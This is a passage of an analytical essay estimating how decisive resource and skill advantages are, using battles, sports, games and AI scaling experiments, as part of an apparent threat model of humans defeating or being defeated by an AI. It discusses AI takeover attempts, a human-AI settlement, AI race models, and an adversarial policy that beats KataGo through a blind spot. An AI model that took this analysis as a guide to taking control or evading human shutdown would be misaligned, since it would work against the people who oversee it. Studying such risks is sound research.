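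If we are unsure of an opponent's chance of winning each round, we can't calculate the long-run odds from the average chance alone. Suppose we think an opponent is equally likely to have a 10% chance of winning each round or no chance at all. The average is 5% per round, but the probability of defeat within 100 rounds is about 50%, compared with about 99% if we knew the chance was 5%. Surviving many rounds would also be good evidence that the opponent can't win.

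### A draw between humans and AI

In a draw between humans and AI, the AI wouldn't have taken control, and humans wouldn't have shut it down or regained control of it. The draw might be a settlement, such as the deals or trade that AISafety.info imagines with an AI about as strong as humanity, or just a period in which neither side could finish the conflict.

Humans currently run the world, so a draw that left this unchanged would mostly count as a success for them. But if the AI then gained resources or ability faster than humans did, the draw would only postpone the contest until humans' odds were worse. The delay would help humans if they used it to find weaknesses in their security or build better defences.

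The number of defeats each side could survive also matters. Defeating one dangerous system wouldn't stop somebody from building another, whereas a human defeat might be permanent. Even a 1% chance of human defeat per attempt would add up over many independent attempts to take control. But the attempts might not be independent, because people who had survived one would have good reason to shut down similar systems and restrict new ones. A failed first attempt could then make a second much less likely to succeed, or prevent it.

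## How decisive have battles, virtual wars and sports been?

The calculations so far assumed values of m, but economists have also estimated it from the records of real contests. Two estimates from battles are 0.70 and 3.42. A side with ten times its rival's input would win 83% of the time at the lower estimate and 99.96% at the higher one.

### Two estimates from battles

Both figures come from Hwang. The lower one is based on 315 battles from Bodart's 1908 catalogue. Hwang calls these wars seventeenth-century, although 108 of the battles belong to the War of the Spanish Succession, which began in 1701. Hwang uses the number of soldiers, which ranged from 1,000 to 260,000, as the input and allows for differences between armies and between wars.

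The estimate of 0.70 implies that an army twice as large as its opponent would win 62% of the time. Its standard error is 0.12, so values from about 0.5 to 0.9 are plausible. Hwang in effect tossed a coin to decide which side of each battle to treat as Alan. When he instead entered every battle twice, once from each side, the estimate rose to 0.80.

The ratio form fitted these battles better than the difference form. A standard measure of fit is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a formula gives to the actual results. It was −188.2 for the ratio form and −200.8 for the difference form, so the ratio form made the whole set of results about 300,000 times as probable. But that advantage accumulated over 315 battles, and neither formula removed much of the uncertainty about who would win each one. On average (a geometric mean), the ratio form gave the actual winner a 55%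 chance and the difference form 53%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The wide range of army sizes helps to separate the two forms. With Hwang's estimates, and leaving aside his adjustments for particular armies and wars, they predict the following:

| Larger army against smaller | Difference form | Ratio form |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 against 1,000 | 50.5% | 62% |
| 20,000 against 10,000 | 55% | 62% |
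| 200,000 against 100,000 | 88% | 62% |

The difference form can fit the largest battles only if a two-to-one advantage in a small battle barely changes the odds. Hwang's integrated form, which includes both the difference and ratio forms, had a log-likelihood of −188.1, hardly better than the ratio form's. When he left out the seven battles with armies of more than 100,000, the integrated form became almost identical to the ratio form.

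The higher estimate of m, 3.42, comes from 188 observations of fighting in the Second World War. At that value, a side with twice its opponent's input would win 91% of the time. The standard error is 0.68, but it may be too small. The lowest recorded ratio, 0.1326, is the reciprocal of the highest, 7.54, and the median is exactly 1, which suggests that the data contain 94 engagements, each counted from both sides. If Hwang didn't adjust the standard error for this double counting, the plausible range for m is about 1.5 to 5.3.

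### Why the two estimates differ

The two estimates use different inputs, so the gap between them may not mean that battles became much more decisive between 1700 and 1940. The older data count soldiers, while the newer data give only the ratio of the two sides' "combat power", a score Trevor Dupuy devised to reflect more than troop numbers. If a score combines troops, weapons and the conditions of the battle, a two-to-one advantage in it is bigger than a two-to-one advantage in soldiers alone.

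Hwang doesn't explain how Dupuy calculated each ratio. If Dupuy included a bonus for the greater effectiveness of German units, and calculated that bonus from the results of the same engagements, the ratios already partly reflect who won. The estimate of m would then be too high.

Other evidence also suggests that the choice of input explains much of the gap. The Dupuy Institute counted how often the smaller force won in two sets of battles, one of them from the Second World War, and found that force ratios did not predict success well in either. The institute's later figures for 672 division-level engagements give no stable estimate of m. Attackers' win rates at roughly equal numbers and at just under three to one imply an m of about 1.8, but replacing the second rate with the lower one at just over three to one gives about 0.7.

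### What else wins battles

In *On the Production of Victory*, Rotte and Schmidt (2002) analysed battles from 1600 to 1973 to find out which factors predicted success for the attacker. Their data came from Dupuy's research organisation, whose historians had judged qualities such as leadership and morale for each battle. Jia and Skaperdas reproduce the results:

| Change in the attacker's favour | Effect on the attacker's chance of winning |
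|---|---|
| Better leadership | +45 percentage points |
| Better morale | +27 |
| Better intelligence | +26 |
| Better logistics | +20 |
| Surprise | +14 |
| Force ratio higher by one, such as 3 to 1 instead of 2 to 1 | +5 |
| Better training | −2, not statistically significant |
| Better technology | −6, not statistically significant |

"Intelligence" here means information about the enemy, so the 26 points are not an estimate of what a cleverer army would gain. Leadership is closer to cognitive ability, although it also includes traits such as courage and authority.

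Rotte and Schmidt emphasise that numbers remained crucial throughout the period, but an effect of five points isn't large. If attackers won between 50% and 70% of the time at the average force ratio of about 2.2 to 1, that effect corresponds to an m of about 0.5, which is in the same range as Hwang's estimate for the older battles. The 0.5 figure holds leadership, morale and the other factors constant.

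Better weapons may still matter despite the result for technology. Armies in the same war often had similar equipment, so the data may contain few large gaps. The effect could also depend on how well each side used its equipment. In a 2004 book that Hwang summarises, Biddle argued that doctrine and tactics largely decide modern battles and can sometimes make superior numbers almost irrelevant.

### Hindsight and poor measurement

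The historians who scored leadership and morale knew who had won. If they tended to credit the winner with better leaders, the 45-point effect is too large. Jia and Skaperdas report that Reiter and Stam defended the data in 1998, arguing that hindsight would have produced extremely strong correlations between the scores and victory, but only a few significant ones appeared. This is only partly reassuring, because Rotte and Schmidt found significant effects for six of their nine factors, including a very strong one for leadership.

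Hindsight can also distort the estimated effect of numbers, even when soldier counts are accurate. If leadership scores partly reflect who won, researchers will credit leadership with some victories that numbers caused, and so underestimate the effect of numbers. If they instead combine such scores into the input, hindsight makes their estimate of m too high.

Mistakes in the counts usually make the estimate of m too low. If the records show Alan with a three-to-one advantage in some battles where his real advantage was smaller, and with no advantage in others where he had one, his win rate will look much the same at both ratios. In an ordinary linear regression, if random error accounted for half of the variation in the recorded inputs, the estimated effect would be half the true one. The reduction is similar, though not exactly the same, for the formulas here.

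Many things that help an army are never recorded as numbers. Jia and Skaperdas note that researchers therefore use substitutes, such as headcounts for fighting strength in battles or casualties for the resources each side put into a civil war. Casualties are an especially awkward substitute because losing a battle can cause them.

### When the result affects the inputs

Armies can grow or shrink during a battle depending on how it is going. Suppose Alan and Bob each start with 1,000 soldiers. Bob begins to lose, sends in another 500 and loses anyway. A historian who counts everyone involved will record that 1,500 soldiers lost to 1,000, which makes numbers look less useful than they are. If Bob instead withdraws 500 soldiers and the historian counts only those who stayed, the historian will record that 500 lost to 1,000, which makes numbers look more useful than they are.

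Jia and Skaperdas point out that a side close to victory may also pull troops out because it no longer needs them. This lowers the winner's recorded input and therefore the estimate of m. They expect this problem to be smaller in large battles, where both sides are more likely to have committed themselves from the start.

They recommend two remedies. One is to remove the affected battles, but removing every battle in which one side responded to the other would leave very few. The other is to use an instrumental variable, something that changes the size of an army but has no other connection with the result. Good instruments are hard to think of. A bad harvest might reduce the number of soldiers a king could feed, for example, but it would probably also leave the remaining soldiers hungry, which could affect the result.

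A related problem arises before the battle, when each side decides how much to commit. In the basic model of chosen effort, two sides that value the prize equally commit the same amount, however unequal their abilities. A researcher observing such contests would see the abler side usually win, but because both sides always committed equally, the results would not show how much committing more improves a side's odds.

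### Battles that nobody fought

Most commanders try to avoid battles they expect to lose. If a small army fights only when it has some other advantage, it will win more often than its size alone would suggest, and the estimate of m will be too low.

Suppose m is really 2, and Bob, who has half as many soldiers as Alan, accepts battle only when each of his soldiers is 1.5 times as effective as one of Alan's. Alan's real advantage is then 1.33 to 1, and he wins 64% of these battles. A researcher who knows only the headcounts will see a two-to-one advantage that wins 64% of the time and conclude that m is 0.83. If their soldiers were equally effective, Alan would have won 80% of the battles that Bob refused.

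The bias can also go the other way, because a rich state may have both a larger army and better soldiers. If Alan has twice as many soldiers as Bob, each 1.5 times as effective, Alan wins 75% of the time even when m is 1. A researcher who attributes Alan's whole advantage to numbers will estimate m at about 1.6. Hwang's adjustments for particular armies correct some of this bias, but only if each army's quality stayed much the same from one battle to the next.

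Battle records also contain few of the very uneven contests that people worry about most, because a side that is outnumbered a hundred to one usually avoids battle by surrendering, hiding or running away. According to the Dupuy Institute, most of the Second World War engagements it studied had force ratios between 1.5 and 4.

### Mixing different eras

Decisiveness may also change over time. Rotte and Schmidt divide the years since 1600 into seven periods of military technology, while Jia and Skaperdas mention another scheme with only two, split at 1800. Statistical tests for such breaks are weak and mostly designed for simpler models, so the divisions are partly a matter of judgment. Hwang's older battles span the first two of the seven periods.

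A single estimate of m from several eras will usually be too high for some and too low for others, and it can misrepresent the effect of large advantages. If half of the battles in a data set had an m of 0.70 and the other half had an m of 3.42, a side with a two-to-one advantage would win 77% of the time, which implies an m of 1.7. A side with a ten-to-one advantage would win 92% of the time, which implies an m of only 1.0. A researcher might conclude that big advantages bring diminishing returns, although m does not change with the size of the advantage in either half of the data.

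### Battles in a virtual world

To avoid some of these problems, Mildenberger and Pietri used records from the online game EVE Online (identified in an earlier version of the study, Massoni, Mildenberger and Pietri, 2016, *Comparing Contest Success Functions*). Players build and buy spaceships, and they permanently lose any that an enemy destroys. With the developer's help, the researchers compiled a database of 19,229 battles from January 2011. They used military spending as the input, which is much easier to measure in a game than in a war.

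The relative-difference form predicted the results better than the ratio form, Hirshleifer's logistic curve or the linear form. The relative-difference form depends on the ratio of the two forces, so this finding agrees with Hwang's conclusion that relative size matters more than absolute size.

Selection is a problem even when the records are accurate, because players can often run from a stronger fleet. If those who stay mostly failed to escape, the weaker side will do worse than it would in a planned battle, but if they stay because they have a good plan, it will do better. A destroyed ship is also much easier to replace than a real army, so players may accept fights that a real commander would avoid.

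### Basketball and football

In sport, unequal teams are scheduled to play each other whether or not the weaker one wants to, which removes much of the selection. The scores are also reliable, but it is hard to find an input that we can measure before or during the game without looking at the result.

Jia (2006), in *An Empirical Study of Contest Success Functions*, used players' pay to study American professional basketball from 1991 to 2004. He multiplied each player's pay per minute by the minutes he played and added up the results for each team. He estimated m at 1.27, with a standard error of 0.03. Jia reports 29,066 games but only about ten player records per game, roughly the number of players one team uses, so the data probably include each game twice. Even then, the estimate would be quite precise.

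Pay leaves out a lot of what makes a team good. Jia also estimated a multiplier for every team, ranging from 0.62 for the Memphis Grizzlies to 2.18 for the Utah Jazz. If both teams had the same pay on court, Utah would beat Memphis 78% of the time. Teams can also adjust their inputs during a game, much as armies can in a battle. A team that is far ahead may rest its expensive stars, which would lower the winner's recorded input and make the estimate of m too low.

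The exponents in *An Application of Contest Success Functions for Draws on European Soccer* are not directly comparable with m, because many football matches end in draws. In the formula that fitted best, the odds of winning rather than losing equal the ratio of the teams' market values raised to the power 0.76. Ignoring home advantage, a team worth ten times as much as its opponent would win 66% of matches, draw 23% and lose 12%. Playing at home helps a team about as much as doubling its market value.

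| Contest | Input | m | Chance with a 2:1 advantage | Chance with a 10:1 advantage | Ratio needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older European battles | Soldiers | 0.70 | 62% | 83% | 685 |
| European football, draws excluded | Players' market value | 0.76 | 63% | 85% | 434 |
| American basketball | Pay on court | 1.27 | 71% | 95% | 37 |
| Second World War | Combat power | 3.42 | 91% | 99.96% | 3.8 |

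The last column mostly shows how far we would have to extrapolate. The largest army in Hwang's older data was only 260 times the size of the smallest, so a ratio of 685 is outside the range of that data.

A different measure of a team's strength would give a different m, so the table doesn't show that basketball is inherently more decisive than seventeenth-century war. Even with the same measure, the football exponent is about 1.06 in England and 0.61 in France. The rules are essentially identical, and the study doesn't establish why the exponents differ.

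### Telling the formulas apart

Sports data also support formulas based on relative inputs. In *The shape of success*, Peeters (2010) compared the ratio and difference forms in the four major American sports leagues and found that the ratio form fitted better.

Formulas that give similar odds for close contests and different odds only for unequal ones are much harder to tell apart. When Alan has 110 units and Bob has 100, the ratio form with m at 4 gives Bob a 40.6% chance of winning, and the difference form with k at 0.04 gives him 40.1%. Even if we knew both parameters in advance, we would need about 70,000 such contests to expect the evidence to favour the correct formula by 20 to 1. When Alan has 200 units and Bob still has 100, Bob's chances are 5.9% and 1.8%, and between 100 and 150 contests would be enough.

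Psychologists also had difficulty telling whether the logistic curve fits better than the probit, which assumes normally distributed luck. Jia and Skaperdas describe one study from the 1960s in which the probit did considerably better on three data sets, and another in which the logistic curve did better on all six. A later survey concluded that a reliable test would need an unrealistic amount of data. A study of the 1986 National League baseball season also found very little difference between the models it compared.

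Jia and Skaperdas suggest comparing models with a Bayesian method, which measures how probable each model made the observed results, averaged over the plausible values of its parameters. They report that when Jia applied it to basketball, the probit did best. The probit gives a very weak side a much lower chance of winning than the logistic curve does, but professional basketball teams are all fairly good, so the result mainly shows which curve is better within their range of ability.

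### From battles to wars

Even if we knew m precisely for battles, we could not infer from it alone how decisive wars are, because luck can average out over many battles. With m at 0.70, an army with a two-to-one advantage wins 62% of its battles. If the battles were independent and the side that won most of them won the war, the stronger army would win 75% of wars with seven battles and 89% of wars with 25. Treating each 25-battle war as a single contest, its m would be about 3.

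Studies of actual conflicts between states don't show such a strong advantage. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019), Carroll and Kenkel tested the capability ratio that political scientists normally use, which combines measures such as population, steel production and military spending. It predicted how military disputes ended barely better than random guessing. They then used machine learning to build another score from the same data, and it did about ten times as well. Part of the problem was therefore how the standard ratio combined the data, so a low m for that ratio wouldn't prove that national strength hardly matters.

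Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) covers more unequal conflicts. He found that in wars since 1800 where one side had at least ten times the other's material power, the stronger side won only about 70% of the time. Since 1950, the weaker side has won about half. Taken at face value, a 70% chance of winning with at least a tenfold advantage means an m of no more than about 0.4.

However, his measure describes what the two sides possessed, which may differ greatly from what they used. A great power that sends a tenth of its strength to a distant war may have no advantage where the fighting takes place. It can also withdraw when the war becomes too expensive, which counts as a victory for the weaker side even though the great power's army could have kept fighting. A state that expected to be destroyed if it lost would have much less reason to stop, but few of the strong states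 in these wars expected that.

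## What do games and other tests with AI show about decisiveness?

Someone who trains a game-playing program knows how much computing power went into it, whereas historians can only estimate what each army brought to a battle. The trainer can also have the program play thousands of games against programs that received more or less computing power. In three board games, such experiments put m, the decisiveness of an advantage in computing power, between about 0.55 and 1.25.

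### Computing power in board games

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex. Players take turns placing tokens, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. The networks learned with AlphaZero, a method in which a program improves by playing against itself. Jones saved 2,800 versions of the networks at different stages of training and ran about 700 million games between them.

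A Hex program with twice its opponent's computing power won about two-thirds of its games, as it would in the lottery. Jones noticed that this resembles a contest in which the best of many attempts wins. Perhaps each program has a pool of strategies that grows with its computing power, but Jones thought the resemblance might also be a coincidence. The match with the lottery is only approximate, because Jones's fitted curve rises by 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in computing power. That makes m about 1.25, so a program with twice its opponent's computing power would win 70% of the time.

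Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, used the same method on Connect Four and on Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players rotate parts of the board. They measured the effect of network size, when every network trained for as long as it could benefit, and the effect of computing power. Here are their exponents with the one for Hex, converted into expected scores (a draw counts as half a win):

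| Game and input | m | Score with a 10:1 advantage | Score with a 1,000:1 advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, computing power | 1.25 | 95% | 99.98% |
| Connect Four, network size | 0.88 | 88% | 99.8% |
| Pentago, network size | 0.87 | 88% | 99.8% |
| Connect Four and Pentago, computing power | 0.55 | 78% | 98% |

None of these games has dice or hidden cards, yet a program with ten times the computing power loses more than a fifth of the points in Connect Four. A game without luck in its rules can therefore have low decisiveness for a particular input. Programs usually beat humans heavily because they are far more skilled, and these exponents can't be used to work out how much computing power a human brain is equivalent to.

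Neumann and Gros don't know why the exponent for Hex is more than twice theirs. The gap may come from differences between the games, or from Jones varying the depth of the networks as well as their width. Neumann and Gros also calculate that in another team's experiment with simulated humanoids playing football, strength grew roughly as the square root of the amount of training data.

A program can also use computing power during a game to look further ahead. Jones found that a program given ten times as much training could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much computing power during the game. Two programs with the same total computing power may differ in strength, depending on how their developers divide it between training and play.

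### Where more computing power stops helping

All these curves flatten at perfect play. Jones's best programs matched a perfect player even on the largest board, so more training could not improve their results. Two perfect Connect Four programs score equally, even if one has a thousand times the computing power. Larger games take more computing power to reach this limit. In Hex, each one-step increase in board size multiplied the computing power needed for perfect play by seven.

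*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that larger networks can also play worse. In checkers and in Oware, a game in which players capture each other's pieces, strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Other Oware networks, trained with different settings, became stronger, so the first networks had not reached perfect play.

In both games, pieces leave the board as play goes on, so many games end in the same few nearly empty positions. The largest Oware networks evaluated these endings more accurately than smaller networks did, but lost what they had learned about openings, which matter far more. Neumann and Gros consider this the likely cause of the decline, though the evidence is clearer for Oware than for checkers.

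The rule that more input never lowers a side's chance of winning can still hold despite this, if input means the resources a side has available. A developer that tests its programs before relying on them can go back to the smaller network if the large one plays badly.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, point out that playing strength may grow without limit while win rates can't exceed 100%. A program 100 times as strong as the human champion scores 99% against them. Making it another 100 times stronger raises its score to only 99.99%. A cheap smartphone can already beat the world chess champion, so a more expensive machine would do almost no better against humans.

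Extra strength still improves a program's odds against other programs. Suppose two developers start level in a game with no ceiling on strength, and m is 0.55. One increases its computing power tenfold every year and the other threefold. Both may soon beat every human nearly every time, but the first developer's odds against the second rise from about 2 to 1 after one year to about 27 to 1 after five. Fogelson and colleagues add that perfect play or frequent draws may limit strength in some games.

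### How much skill is a rook worth?

In those experiments, both sides had equal positions. Handicap games also vary the resources, so they come closer to showing how much skill can make up for a shortage of material.

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program with versions that start the game without one or more pieces. In November 2025, one of them played 31 games in Jerusalem, starting each without a rook, against human players whose ratings averaged 2166. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the program won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. The humans had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, while the program moved quickly and played up to 12 games at once.

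From these results, the project estimates that the program would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 when it starts without a rook, and with a player rated about 2600 when it starts without a knight. It does much better in fast games. Without a rook, it scored 75% against grandmasters from the world's top 50, which corresponds to a rating of about 2900.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a harder test, in which the program started without its queen and its opponents without only a knight. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games against it, with three minutes per player plus one second a move. The program performed at a rating of about 2600, and only one player, the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, finished ahead of it, by 20 points to 14.

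*Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) puts the strongest ordinary chess engine, Stockfish, at about 3600. If we assume that Leela would be about as strong with all its pieces, we can work out the rating gap that each handicap offsets:

| Handicap | Speed for the human | Human rating for an even match | Rating gap offset | Expected odds without the handicap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Slow | 2600 | 1,000 | 316 to 1 |
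| Rook | Slow | 2400 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 |
| Rook | Fast | 2900 | 700 | 56 to 1 |
| Queen for a knight | Fast | 2600 | 1,000 | 316 to 1 |

These rating gaps are approximate. *Giraffe* (2015), a paper about an earlier chess program, warned that humans and computers had played too few officially rated games to link their ratings accurately. Many of the Jerusalem players were also teenagers or young adults who may have been better than their ratings.

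Even so, a small difference in material can cancel a large difference in skill. The project values a knight at about 3 pawns, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8, so each side starts with 37 pawns' worth of material. Without a rook, the program has 33 to the human's 37, which gives the human a material advantage of only 12%. If that offsets odds of 1,000 to 1, m must be about 60 for material in the ratio form. The same calculation for a knight gives 68. Both are far above the 0.70 that Hwang estimated for soldiers in older battles.

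The material's value isn't fixed, though, since a rook offsets 1,200 points when the human has time to think and only 700 when they have to hurry. In Jerusalem, nobody who started a rook ahead beat the program without an accuracy score of at least 97%, which compares a player's moves with an engine's. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports a match in which the grandmaster Liang started a knight ahead. Liang lost six and drew four of the ten games played at three minutes plus two seconds a move, but won one and drew three of the four games at other speeds. A simple multiplier for intelligence wouldn't account for this, because a resource is worth less to someone who makes mistakes using it.

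A small positional advantage can also matter. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, a forum thread, reports a survey of fast games without a queen. The program could match players rated 160 points higher when it had White, and so moved first, than when it had Black. A 160-point difference is equivalent to odds of about 2.5 to 1.

### Playing the opponent

Chess programs became good at handicap games only recently. According to *Search-contempt* (2025), even the top engines could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 in such games before 2023. An ordinary engine assumes that its opponent will find the best reply, so when it is a rook down, it rates every move as losing. The handicap versions search for positions in which a human is likely to make a mistake.

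More search can undermine this. *Search-contempt* reports that older versions of the program improved only up to about 800 positions examined per move when playing without a queen, or 10,000 without a rook. Beyond that, they began to play like ordinary engines and did worse. A new search method added about 150 rating points against humans. A side short of resources may gain more from understanding its opponent than from calculating further.

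The side with more material can respond by simplifying the game. In the comments on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a person who had played about 15 ordinary chess games describes beating the program in about nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. The commenter exchanged pieces whenever possible. Near the end, the program had so few moves available that a beginner could check each one. According to the post, its data from online games may overstate the program's strength. The Jerusalem organisers offered prize money so that people would play seriously.

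### Two stones in Go

In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board as a handicap. In July 2026, the world's top player, Shin Jinseo, played a three-game match against the program KataGo with a two-stone handicap. He lost the first game and won the next two.

羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, puts the two-stone handicap at about 17 points of territory. Shin also had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not think during his turns. The handicap and the time advantage were meant to make the chances roughly equal, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

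In Lantz's *Go Lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse says that the program FineArt wins about 90% of its casual online games against professionals who get a two-stone handicap and a minute for each move. Those odds of about 9 to 1 correspond to a gap of about 380 rating points, even with the handicap. The full gap is hard to measure because professionals hardly ever beat programs without a handicap.

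A player with a 10% chance in each game would win at least two out of three only 3% of the time. Shin may be better than most professionals, but the slow games probably helped him too. Morse also thinks the organisers had turned down some of the features that make KataGo aggressive in handicap games. The organisers may turn those features back on next year.

In the second game, Shin planned to leave KataGo less room to catch up. He filled a corner with a long, complicated sequence that he had studied with AI beforehand, and won by 4.5 points. He won the third game by 11.5. Like the beginner who exchanged chess pieces, he protected an early advantage by reducing the number of decisions left to make.

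### Dice, cards and the length of a match

Chess ratings spread widely because the better player wins so reliably. *Giraffe* puts a beginner who knows the rules at about 1000, a serious low-level tournament player at 1800 and Magnus Carlsen at 2853. If we multiply the odds along that chain, Carlsen is a favourite over the beginner by about 43,000 to 1. An engine rated 3600 would be a favourite over the beginner by about 3 million to 1.

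Luck narrows this range. Suppose a strong poker player wins an average of 5 units per 100 hands against a weaker one, with a standard deviation of 90 units. After 100 hands, the strong player is ahead 52% of the time, which is equivalent to a gap of 15 points on the chess rating scale. This rises to 71% (156 points) after 10,000 hands and 96% (about 550 points) after 100,000. The players' skill is the same throughout, so a poker rating means little unless we know how many hands make up a contest.

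Backgammon has the same problem, because dice decide many short matches. FIBS, an online backgammon server, deals with it by including the length of the match in its rating formula. If n is the number of points needed to win the match:

Odds = 10^(rating gap × √n / 2000)

A player who leads by 400 rating points wins 61% of one-point matches and 91% of 25-point matches. This is the difference form with ratings as inputs, and its k grows with the square root of the match length because luck averages out at that rate.

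Poker also shows why a single number for strength can mislead. Lantz observes that perfect play protects a player from being exploited, but doesn't win as much as possible from a drunk tourist. The most profitable strategy depends on the opponent's mistakes, and a player who deviates from perfect play to exploit those mistakes becomes exploitable too.

### Go programs with a blind spot

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, a Go program. The attacker won more than 99% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and more than 80% when KataGo looked far enough ahead to be nearly superhuman. It exploited a weakness in KataGo but is bad at Go, and human amateurs beat it easily.

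People can also use the trick, which is to surround a large ring of the program's stones. The program doesn't detect the danger until too late. According to *Human games*, a web page about the research, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine used the method to win 14 of 15 games against a strong online program based on KataGo. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones. Nordic Go Dojo's *Table* lists KataGo's estimates that each extra stone adds 12.5 to 16.5 points, so nine are worth more than 100. With that advantage, a top human player would beat any opponent practically every time.

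Elo ratings cannot describe these results. Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games would make him about 460 Elo points stronger than a program that professionals rarely beat. The attacking program's 99% win rate would put it 800 points above KataGo without search, although amateurs beat the attacking program. The results form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, so we can't multiply the odds along a chain of opponents.

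A side that is much weaker overall may therefore still win if it finds the right flaw in its opponent. But finding this one took a great deal of practice against an opponent that couldn't learn from its defeats. Morse says KataGo's developers like to receive positions it misjudges so that they can train it on them. In a conflict, the stronger side might fix the flaw after the first successful attack, or never give the weaker side the chance to practice.

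### Outside the rules of a game

The rules of all these games limit what a clever player can do. Leela, for example, can't move twice in a row when it is losing. In a conflict without fixed rules, a more intelligent side could look for new weapons, allies or ways to deceive its opponent, which might make intelligence more decisive than it is in chess. The other side could also switch off computers or cut their power, which Shin can't do to KataGo.

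Resources are also much closer to equal in games than they might be in a conflict. When the engine gives up a rook, the human has 12% more material. When Leela starts without its bishops and knights, the human has about 1.5 times as much. An AI with no army might begin a conflict at a far larger disadvantage, while one that already controlled most of the weapons might begin with a large advantage. The handicap results don't show how far skill could offset a hundredfold difference in resources.

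Board games have no physical limits either. A chess program's rook moves as far as a beginner's and never breaks down. Drone racing does have physical limits, because a pilot can't fly faster than the motors allow, however good their judgment. In 2023, an autonomous drone called Swift, built at the University of Zurich, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions flying equivalent drones, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Stockfish's expected odds against Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882 are about 60 to 1 if its own rating is 3600, and about 110 to 1 if it is 3700. Swift may have had a smaller advantage in skill, so we can't tell from its lower odds how much of the difference comes from physical limits.

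## What do existing models of AI conflict assume about decisiveness?

Most published models of AI conflict fix decisiveness at one value or leave it out. Many also describe races between developers or states rather than a fight between AI and humans. These models can apply a contest success function to who builds a superintelligence first without estimating whether humans could defeat it.

### Races between states and between developers

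Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The leader's chance of winning follows the difference form:

Leader's odds = e^(capability gap / σ)

In one model of AI conflict, σ (sigma) is called technological uncertainty, and decisiveness, k, is 1 / σ. The two values of σ compared are 0.1 and 0.2, which make k 10 and 5. With a capability gap of 0.1, the leader wins 73% of the time when k is 10 and 62% when k is 5.

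A state that races while its rival pauses gains an extra 0.15 in capability. But if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which would be a disaster for both states. The table shows how bad that disaster must be, as a multiple of the value of winning safely, before two equally capable states would pause. It assumes that the loser gets nothing. The last row applies the paper's formulas to a value the paper doesn't test.

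| Decisiveness k | Chance of winning if you pause and your rival races | Cost that makes a mutual pause stable | Cost that makes you pause even if your rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 18% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 5% | 2.2 | 53 |

Roussel and colleagues conclude that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium. This conclusion depends only moderately on k if the states trust each other, but heavily if each expects the other to race. They describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formula one of the two states always wins, so σ measures how much luck affects which one.

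*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models developers who decide how tightly to restrict their own technology. Looser restrictions make it stronger, but if any developer goes past an unknown danger point, everyone suffers a catastrophe. If nobody does, the developers compete for a prize under the ratio form.

High decisiveness gives developers a stronger incentive to loosen the restrictions. If one of two equal developers makes its technology 1% stronger, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 50.7% when the decisiveness parameter m is 3, and to 57% when m is 30. Polborn compares these two values of m. Suppose the prize is a tenth as large as the loss from a catastrophe, and the risk of catastrophe grows in proportion to the strength of the technology. In the safest equilibrium, two developers accept a 7% risk of catastrophe when m is 3 and a 42% risk when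 m is 30. The same formula gives a 2% risk when m is 1. Above some value of m, developers drop all restrictions, even if the prize is tiny.

The most alarming results therefore require a very decisive contest. An m of 30 is far above the estimates from battles and team sports, though nobody has measured m for competition between AI developers.

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, call their model an all-pay contest, but it isn't the all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder always wins. If Alan's team invests x and Bob's invests y:

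Alan's probability of winning = a × x / (b + x + y)

Here a is the highest chance of success Alan could have, and b reflects the difficulty of the research, so neither team may succeed. The formula is otherwise the lottery contest success function. Naudé and Dimitri keep m at 1 throughout.

They conclude that only the most competitive team will enter the race. Suppose the prize is $100, b is equivalent to $10 of investment, and a is 0.5 for Alan and 0.45 for Bob. Alan invests $40 and succeeds 40% of the time. Bob stays out, because he would lose money on average whatever he invested.

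A small advantage is enough to exclude Bob here, even though m is only 1, because each team in the model tries to maximise its chance of winning as long as it expects to break even. Alan therefore invests everything he expects to win. Naudé and Dimitri show that the weaker team may enter if the stronger one maximises profit instead. If both teams maximised profit in this example, Alan would invest about $12 and Bob about $10.

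Naudé and Dimitri welcome a small number of competitors because extra teams made a disaster more likely in an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In that model, a team's score is its ability minus its safety precautions, and the team with the highest score always wins, so decisiveness is infinite. Polborn finds instead that two developers are more reckless than three or more if the prize is smaller than the loss from a catastrophe. We can't attribute this disagreement to decisiveness alone, because only the winner's precautions matter in the earlier model, whereas any developer can cause the catastrophe in Polborn's.

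None of these models includes a fight between humans and AI. They build its outcome into the 15% risk, the danger point or the precautions. We can therefore change m or k to learn how hard people would race, but not how likely they would be to survive the AI they built.

### One AI against another

In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how many superintelligences to expect. In their basic model, the first AI tries to disable the second before the second can defend itself. The attack succeeds if:

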